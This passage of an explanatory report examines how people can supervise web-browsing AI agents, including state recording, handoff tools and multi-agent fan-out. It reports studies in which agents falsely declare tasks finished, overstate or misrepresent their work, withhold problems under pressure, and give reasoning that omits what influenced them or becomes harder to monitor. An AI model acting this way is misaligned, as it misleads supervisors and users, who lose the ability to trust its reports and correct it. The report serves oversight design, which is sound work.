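Next, the software compares the page before and after each action. It reads every value in the form, including those outside the viewport, whether or not the agent has read them. A browser keeps a checkbox's initial setting separately from its current one, so the software can usually tell when a box started out ticked and the agent never touched it. This comparison also works when the agent runs a short script instead of clicking. The log may then contain only "ran script", but the comparison still shows which values changed.

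The third step is to read the outgoing request, which the browser can pass to the recording software before encrypting it. Every request has a method, which specifies the kind of operation requested. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, calls a method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the request isn't meant to change anything on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe. POST, which commonly submits a form, is not, and neither are PUT and DELETE.

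With invented names for the fields, the city's form might send this:

`POST /permits/checkout`
`plate=KLM482&months=12&auto_renew=on`

The software can tell from the method that this request may change something, and the contents show what the agent is submitting. Forms don't normally send unticked boxes, so `auto_renew` appears here only because its box is ticked. The software can hold a request like this until the supervisor has seen it, much as ClawBench's test software blocks the last irreversible message.

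Finally, the software confirms the result by looking for the change on a later page or in a receipt. A reply with status code 200 means that the server accepted and handled the request, but not that it saved the right thing. In the permit example, the software could open the user's account page and read the renewal setting.

For the permit, the evidence would build up like this:

| Stage | What the software finds | Entry for automatic renewal |
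|---|---|---|
| The page loads | The box has a tick in it | On, set by the site |
| The agent fills in the form | The agent changes the plate and the term, but not the box | On, left as it was |
| The agent clicks "Continue" | The request contains `auto_renew=on` | On, about to go to the city |
| The payment goes through | The receipt gives the date of the next charge | On, confirmed |

The supervisor doesn't need to read any of these requests. They need one line:

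> Automatic renewal: on, not requested.

Ordinary software can read the "On" in this line from the form. "Not requested" has to come from a person or a model, because it is a judgement about what "renew my parking permit for one year" means. The judgement may be wrong, but a supervisor can check it in a few seconds because they wrote the request. The line should appear before the agent clicks "Continue", since the first two stages have supplied all the information for it by then.

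### What the record can miss

The split between safe and unsafe methods is only a first filter. Many sites use POST for searches, or to report a visitor's behaviour to an advertiser, so the software would flag requests that change nothing the user cares about. Missing a real change is more dangerous. The HTTP standard prohibits site owners from letting a safe request carry out an unsafe action, but a badly built site may still turn on renewal when the browser fetches an address ending in `?renew=on`. Other pages keep a connection open and send changes through it as messages, which have no method. To catch such changes, the software has to compare the account page before and after the visit, whatever requests it recorded.

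Some content is missing from the page structure. If the site draws the order summary as an image, the accessibility tree may not include the price or the renewal. The software can pass a screenshot to a model, but the display would then show the model's inference instead of a recorded fact. This problem is more common with desktop programs, because many have no page structure or requests that the software can read.

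The hardest limit to overcome is that the record can't capture what the site keeps only on its own server. The city could enrol every buyer in automatic renewal without showing a checkbox or sending a field for it. Chen and colleagues point out that some state becomes visible only after an action has succeeded, which here means after the user has paid. The record should make this limit clear with wording such as "No renewal setting found on this page", since "automatic renewal: off" would be a guess.

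A complete record would also contain private data. The recorded requests would include card numbers, messages and the cookies that keep a user signed in, and a thief could use those cookies to enter the account without a password. Designers can reduce this risk by recording a field's name and whether it changed, but not its value ("card number: entered"). This works for passwords, because web pages usually mark password fields, but not for a medical detail typed into an ordinary comment box, which has no such mark.

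Recording can also stop while the user has control, as screenshots did in ChatGPT agent. To fill the gap, the software could compare the non-sensitive fields before and after the takeover and show the agent and the supervisor what changed.

### False reports of success

How much an independent record adds depends on how often the agent's account is wrong. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested this on seven websites whose servers they controlled, so they could check what each agent had really changed. The agents attempted 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault or trap added, such as a "Saved" message for something the site hadn't saved. Every fault left visible signs, and a competent user could work around it.

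On the altered sites, 54 to 85 per cent of the runs that the agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. The table compares the success rate for all runs with the rate for runs the agent declared finished, which is derived from the published failure rates.

| Model | All runs on altered sites that succeeded | Runs declared finished that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 46% |
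| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 15% |

The Gemini and GPT agents declared 99 to 100 per cent of their runs finished, so their declarations gave the supervisor almost no information about whether a run had succeeded. The two Claude models stopped without a declaration in about a third of runs, which made their declarations somewhat more informative.

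In about a sixth of the altered runs, the website returned a success message although the server had changed nothing. Agents failed 70 per cent of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online purchase, received the false message and finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. Yin and colleagues recommend re-reading the relevant part of the site before declaring a run finished. Because a success message can be false, the software that keeps the record can't treat it as confirmation either.

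In about 18 per cent of the failures classified for these six agents, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. A record of state changes could have shown the extra change, which a list of requirements would miss.

The failure rates are high because the researchers set out to make the sites difficult, and newer models have appeared since. The researchers also counted a run as finished whenever the agent marked it as finished, even if its last message didn't claim success. When people tried a sample of the tasks, their first-attempt success rate fell by 10 percentage points on the altered sites, while the agents' rates fell by 18 to 28 points on the full set. But these people were operating the sites themselves, and someone supervising an agent might not look as closely.

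Agents can also misreport their progress partway through a task. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer service agents label each reply with the stage they had reached: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The agents worked through software tools instead of web pages. The researchers determined the true stage by replaying the conversation and checking the resulting state.

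GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled more than 87 per cent of replies correctly before acting and after finishing, but no more than 11.5 per cent mid-task. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, most of the wrong labels named a stage before anything had been changed. These errors would be particularly misleading to a supervisor deciding whether to stop the agent, who would think there was nothing to undo.

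After the researchers allowed for its non-standard formatting, GPT-6 Astra gave the correct stage for every mid-task reply but for only 48.1 per cent of replies after completion. When it was wrong, it named an earlier stage. This is safer than naming a later one, but a user who believed the label might ask the agent to place an order again. Wang and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't rely only on the model's reports to decide whether to continue a task.

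Studies of other agents describe similar errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 per cent of the claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "All changes are in place" after adding a drop-down menu to one form, though separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed failures that users had described and found that the agent had misrepresented what it did in 10.3 per cent of them. Because the sample includes only failures, this isn't the rate across all tasks.

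Some of these agents may have failed to notice their errors, and telling them to check again could help. *DecepEval* (2026) suggests that this won't always be enough. When its tests put agents under pressure to report success, the agents more often recognised the true state and then withheld a problem or overstated how much they had completed. Such an agent could re-read the page and still give a false report, so the software that keeps the record should re-read the page and show the supervisor the result.

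Agents may be misreporting their work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to lead a model to misrepresent its work, for example by claiming a check it hadn't made. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself and warns that the rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

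### Whether stated reasons show what drove a choice

A supervisor might use the record to find out what the agent did and the agent's account to find out why. The account can explain why only if the reason it gives influenced the agent's choice.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers give it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that the user prefers it. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

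Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training method mattered more than its size. These figures depend partly on the scoring method, since the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three ways.

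A model's reasoning trace can omit a hint that influenced the model without being false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work arguing that the trace may just be incomplete, because the model had a limited budget for writing it. This distinction matters to a researcher studying whether models mislead people, but it makes little difference to a supervisor, because the influence is missing from the display either way.

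A default setting on a web page could act like one of these hints. The agent may leave automatic renewal on because the site had already ticked the box, then write that the order matches the user's request. None of these experiments used web pages, so they don't show how often this happens.

Which text the display shows also matters. Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged hints in their reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but in their answers in only about 28.6 per cent. A display that showed only the agent's final message would omit most of these acknowledgements.

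Newer models may put less into their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's standard tests, a second model answered questions about what each model had done. It did worse with Astra than with Sol when it saw the reasoning, either alone or with the actions and final answers, but better when it saw only the actions and final answers.

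OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra's reasoning was longer. It remained in two sets of tests, partly because the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" for an answer that something else had influenced. In one of these sets, which used health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A designer therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning always reveals more about what influenced an answer than the answer itself does.

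OpenAI adds that its broader worries about monitoring come largely from tests that pushed the model to avoid detection. It also says that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In difficult computer and browser tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra produced an unintended outcome 3 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Sol.

The fall in monitorability is still a reason not to design a display that depends on reasoning a later version of the model may no longer write. But the reasoning is worth keeping while it is available, because in OpenAI's tests the second model did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. According to the company, actions are usually enough to identify serious destruction, but often not enough to tell an honest mistake from deliberately poor work.

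An agent's stated reasoning may be correct and still not match the action it takes next. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated reasoning and actual actions of agents that operate phone apps with the correct next step. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and test set, correct reasoning with a wrong action was more common than the reverse. The largest model still made this error in more than 10 per cent of steps on one test set.

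Dong and colleagues tested open models from 2025, and their exact-match scoring may have penalised some actions that would also have worked. Still, a supervisor who read only "turn off automatic renewal" would approve of it, even if the agent then tapped something else. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) defines a faithful step as one that the screen supports and whose action matches the stated intent. A supervisor can check that match if the record shows the name of the control the agent used and what changed.

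### Whether stated reasons still help people find errors

Defenders of the agent's account can accept all this and still argue that a stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model made its decision, because the supervisor can spot mistakes in it.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, offer some support for showing the agent's account. Fifty people checked solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the solutions. Participants identified the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, and 60 per cent of the time with a direct answer. They also wrongly flagged fewer correct solutions with the reasoning than with a direct answer (7.7 per cent against 12.5 per cent).

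More structure didn't always help. In the most popular format, which gave a plan and then carried it out, participants located only 57.1 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms 19.2 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that a direct answer has few steps in which to locate an error, which makes the comparison with it less impressive.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for logic questions from a law school entrance test. Explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and helped people recover from errors most often, ahead of explanations by experts. The pattern didn't hold for visual puzzles, and the researchers conclude that the best form of help depends on the task and the evidence people have.

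That condition limits how far these results apply to computer-using agents. A logic question gives the reader everything needed to check the explanation, and Lim and colleagues put their errors into the text that participants were reading. But when a supervisor sees "The summary shows a one-year permit, so I'll continue", the sentence is true, and the error is that it leaves out the box. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect, and those who missed an error trusted the model nearly as much as people who had read flawless reasoning.

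An agent's stated reasons therefore help a person catch mistakes that appear in them, and an independent record helps catch some of the mistakes that don't. The permit task can involve both kinds. Suppose the user has two cars and didn't say which one the permit was for.

| What goes wrong | What the agent writes | What the record shows | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses the car | "I chose KLM 482 because it was first in the list." | Plate: KLM 482 | The agent's reason |
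| The agent overlooks the box | "The permit is for one year. Continuing to payment." | Automatic renewal: on | The record |
| The agent tries to clear the box and fails | "I turned off automatic renewal." | Automatic renewal: on | The conflict between the two |
| The city enrols every buyer without saying so | "The permit is for one year. Continuing to payment." | No renewal setting found | Neither, until a receipt or a charge arrives |

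The first case is the best argument for keeping the agent's account. The record shows which car the agent chose, and only the reason shows that it was a guess. The third is an argument for putting the two sources next to each other, because each would look fine on its own to someone who didn't know about the other. With both, the display might read:

> Automatic renewal: **on**, not requested. Read from the form just now.
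>
> The agent's account: "I turned off automatic renewal." **This doesn't match the form.**
>
> Turn off renewal / Keep it on / Open the page

The display should take settings, amounts and recipients from the record wherever it can, and label the agent's words as the agent's. Software can find a plain conflict like this one by comparing the record with the agent's words, although a model may have to interpret those words first. In the fourth case, the display can at best report before payment that it found no renewal setting and couldn't check the city's terms. Unlike a green tick, that report gives the supervisor a reason to open the terms.

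## Supervising several agents and returning to one after an absence

A fleet manager renewing parking permits for a dozen vans in different cities could assign an agent to each renewal. Designers disagree about whether someone in this position should follow one agent closely or divide their attention among many.

A supervisor who follows one run already knows what the agent has entered and why, so they can judge its next action quickly. Their display needs to show the current page and that action in detail. But watching one agent from start to finish saves little time. Someone supervising several agents mainly needs to see which one requires a decision and how urgent it is. Most of what is on the agents' screens would distract them.

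Some programmers already work with many agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, found that 28.6 per cent of users inside OpenAI had run five or more agents at once at some point, and only 10.7 per cent had never run more than one. Most users outside the company still did most of the work themselves.

Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) said that when they turned to another task, they had to keep track of both that task and the agent, because the agent might finish, stall or ask for input at any moment.

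### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers have an estimate for this, called fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), built it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. While one robot works unattended, the person can deal with others, so

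fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1.

Suppose each of the fleet manager's agents works for nine minutes before it needs an answer, and the manager takes one minute to read the question and answer it. The manager could then handle 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 agents.

One minute is enough only if the manager already knows what the agent is doing. A manager coming from another agent first has to catch up. If that takes two minutes, each interaction lasts three minutes, and fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4.

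Olsen and Goodrich call this step context acquisition and thought it probably contributed most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They counted it as part of the interaction, so a designer who times only the answer will overestimate how many agents a person can manage. They also expected it to take longer as the number of robots grows, which the equation doesn't account for if IT is fixed.

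If a better display cut the two minutes to half a minute, fan-out would rise from 4 to 7. To get the same increase by making the agents more independent, a developer would have to double the time they can work alone, from nine minutes to 18.

The equation also assumes that the person responds the moment a robot needs them. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that this can't hold, because requests overlap and people overlook some of them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time (WT) that results:

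fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

With invented waiting times, the manager's capacity shrinks like this:

| Time added for each interaction | Running total | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering the question: 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 |
| Understanding the situation again: 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Waiting while the manager deals with another agent: 1 minute | 4 minutes | 3.25 |
| Waiting before the manager notices the request: 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 |

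Even at these figures, the manager has no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each agent needs three minutes of attention in every 12, the manager is busy 50 per cent of the time with two agents and 75 per cent with three.

### The evidence from drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulation where 12 people, most with piloting experience, each supervised four drones. The drones flew a planned mission, and participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened.

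The longest delays came from problems that participants hadn't noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a problem and 35 seconds in the queue. Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The 36 per cent reduction came with the most automated version, in which the software carried out the attack unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Participants still lost track of drones even though the software did most of the routine work.

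One of the other versions predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed attention. A display for several web agents could cause the same distraction if it showed supervisors a plan they were tempted to keep rearranging. But only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The researchers also couldn't measure context acquisition separately, because mouse movements don't show when someone has understood a situation. The two minutes in the permit example is not based on a measurement.

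This applies to web agents only by analogy. An agent paused at an approval request usually does no harm, whereas a drone keeps flying while it waits. But the four drones were alike, and one person's web tasks may include a permit, a hotel booking and an insurance claim, each with its own rules to remember.

Supervisors also have more difficulty telling when a web agent's neglect time has run out than when a robot's has. The simplest robot that Olsen and Goodrich describe stops when it reaches a tree, but a web agent that reaches the payment page with automatic renewal switched on still appears to be doing well. Fan-out does not measure the quality of the supervisor's decisions, so a supervisor who approved every request without reading it would have an excellent score.

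The finding most likely to carry over to web agents is that a supervisor can lose more time by overlooking a problem than by solving it. Researchers have begun to study web agents directly. *Sidekick* (2026), for example, is about designing communication for people who multitask with computer-use agents.

### What a returning supervisor needs to know

A supervisor who returns to a run after 40 minutes can usually find the right window, but *Omo* (2026) argues that current tools keep agents running while leaving people to recover the context themselves. Its developers give each piece of work a fixed place in a virtual building, hoping that returning there will remind people what they meant to do. They have proposed a study to compare this with clearly named sessions and an ordinary fixed screen layout.

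Wherever the work is, the supervisor needs to know what has changed since they last looked, what is waiting for them, what they can no longer undo and how long the decision can wait. For one of the vans, with invented details, a summary might read:

> Van RTB 207, one-year permit. You last looked at 10:20.
>
> - **Changed since then:** The agent signed in, entered the plate and reached the order summary.
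> - **Waiting for you:** Automatic renewal is on. Should the agent keep it on or turn it off?
> - **Can't be undone:** The agent sent the city a copy of the van's registration at 10:31. It hasn't paid anything.
> - **Answer needed by:** 11:15, when the city's site signs the agent out.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an action went through. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeating an action that may already have changed something outside the agent's system could duplicate it. If the connection failed just after the agent clicked "Pay" and a returning supervisor told it to try again, the agent might buy a second permit. The summary should show "payment sent, not confirmed" so that somebody checks the account before retrying.

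The deadline matters because several agents may be waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models someone who is available only now and then and can answer at most one question at a time. A question that an agent could have answered itself may then delay one that only the person can answer.

Olsen and Goodrich considered three ways of choosing which robot to attend to next. Taking the robots in turn requires no thought but ignores urgency. Letting the person choose from an overview takes longer as the number of robots grows. Software can instead rank the robots by need, but if it measures need by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even when it should be abandoned. An agent stuck on a broken website could take up all of a supervisor's attention in the same way.

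The agent could write the summary, but it may leave out something important. In a pilot test for *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent moving database tables had to stop partway, leave a note and later resume from the note alone. When it chose what to write, it succeeded in all 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50 tables and one of 20 with 200. In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the only thing missing was the number of tables it had already moved. With the full history instead of a note, it succeeded in at least 19 of 20 runs at every size.

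The reader in that test was an agent and the task was artificial, but a person would have been missing the same number. Fixed fields make such an omission easier to prevent. *StructAgent* (2026) keeps a readable snapshot of the current requirements, the values that later steps will need and the evidence for completed work, so the agent can resume without rereading its whole history. A supervisor would also need the deadline and the list of irreversible actions.

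### Handing a run to a person and back

When Cloudflare launched its live view, a developer's script had to work out for itself when the person had finished, for example by checking whether the page had changed. In July 2026 the company introduced a formal way to pause and resume, announced in *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop*. Cloudflare's documentation, *Human in the Loop*, sets out the procedure:

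1. The script reaches something it can't or shouldn't do, such as entering a password.
2. It starts listening for a signal that the person has finished.
3. It requests a live view link for the tab concerned and sends the link to the person.
4. It issues a handoff command with written instructions, then waits.
5. The person opens the link, does the work in the agent's browser and selects "Done" or "Failed".
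6. Cloudflare sends the signal when the person finishes or the time runs out.
7. The script resumes, knowing whether the person succeeded.

The person may know only what the instructions say about the run. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the operator has to review the items in a shopping cart, select "Done" if they approve and otherwise give a reason. In another, the operator has two minutes to follow the instruction "Click the 'I agree' checkbox and submit". Someone who sees only that instruction doesn't know what they are agreeing to or on whose behalf, so they are clicking for the agent rather than supervising it.

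Developers also have to set two time limits that can conflict. A handoff can stay open for up to 30 minutes, or indefinitely if the developer sets no limit, but the live view link expires after five minutes by default. In Cloudflare's sample code, the person has ten minutes to finish and the link lasts five. Anyone who sees the message after seven minutes may find the task still open but the link expired.

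In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for organisations to build their own agents, a computer-using agent emails its question to a named person. This feature is still in preview. The email identifies the agent, states what information or yes-or-no answer is needed, gives the deadline and links to a record of the agent's activity. The person can reply by email or beside that record. If nobody replies, the run stays paused until the deadline and then stops.

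The email shows what is waiting and for how long. Microsoft's list of the email's main fields doesn't include what the agent has already changed or what can't be undone, so the person has to follow the link to find out. Microsoft also warns against relying on these requests as a safeguard, because a model decides when to send them and may fail to send one when it should. It tells reviewers not to put passwords or card numbers in their replies, which the organisation may store. Cloudflare's procedure is better for entering such details, because the person types them directly into the website.

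### Two displays for several agents

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents agents as workers in a cartoon office, each at its own desk. The overview shows every session at once, with its running time and recent activity. Opening a desk shows the agent's task, its files and its steps, which the user can view as a list of events, a timeline or a technical log. The user can interrupt the agent with a message or rewrite its task.

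Eight people each answered questions about two finished runs, using AgentGUI for one and the agent's standard viewer for the other. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the standard viewer, and answered 93 per cent correctly compared with 80. One person's score of 50 per cent with the standard viewer accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. Participants studied one run at a time, and the runs involved training a model and writing prompts, not using websites. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a well-organised record helps people find out faster what an agent did, but the claim that such a display would help someone steer several web agents at once still rests on analogy.

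*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) organises the overview by goal instead of by agent. For a trip to San Francisco, it shows progress on the flight, hotel and itinerary, and hides the smaller steps. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, OrchVis flags both, and only the affected work pauses. The user can then open a panel that shows the agents and steps involved and suggests repairs, with the predicted cost and risk of each.

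OrchVis also scores how well each goal is being met:

S = (strict requirements met ÷ all strict requirements) + λ × (preferences met ÷ all preferences).

The weight λ determines how much preferences count toward a plan's score. If it is 0.5, a plan that breaks one of four strict requirements but satisfies every preference scores 1.25, while a plan that meets all four requirements and no preferences scores 1.00. OrchVis separately reports whether the goal has been achieved, and an overview should show that first. Zhou plans user studies but hasn't reported any, so it isn't known whether people would notice a conflict sooner with this display than with a list of agents.

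### How developers divide their attention

The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* put most of their effort into the time before and after a run. The study describes four kinds of work:

| Kind of oversight | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, though some kept the default settings |
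| Joint planning | Drafted the design with the agent, split up the task, or wrote the crucial piece of code themselves |
| Monitoring | Rarely watched, but noticed when a run took unusually long |
| Later review | Read the changes and tested them, very strictly for important systems and loosely for prototypes |

When developers caught a mistake during a run, correcting it often didn't work. One developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. An agent asked to fix one thing might also change others, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

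This way of working suits people who run several agents, since they can plan and review one task at a time. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied people using several coding agents at once. Some participants compared the work to managing staff, and they checked whether an agent was approaching its task sensibly as well as whether it was making progress.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews were only about code, which a developer can usually discard before anyone uses it. Starting again is easy in that case, but not after an agent has paid for a permit.

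For web tasks, the review has to come before the irreversible step. The fleet manager could let all 12 agents reach the order summary and then review the summaries in one sitting. The manager would be interrupted less often and have less context to recover, because the decisions are similar. The sites would have to keep the agents signed in until then, and the manager would have to read the twelfth summary as carefully as the first.
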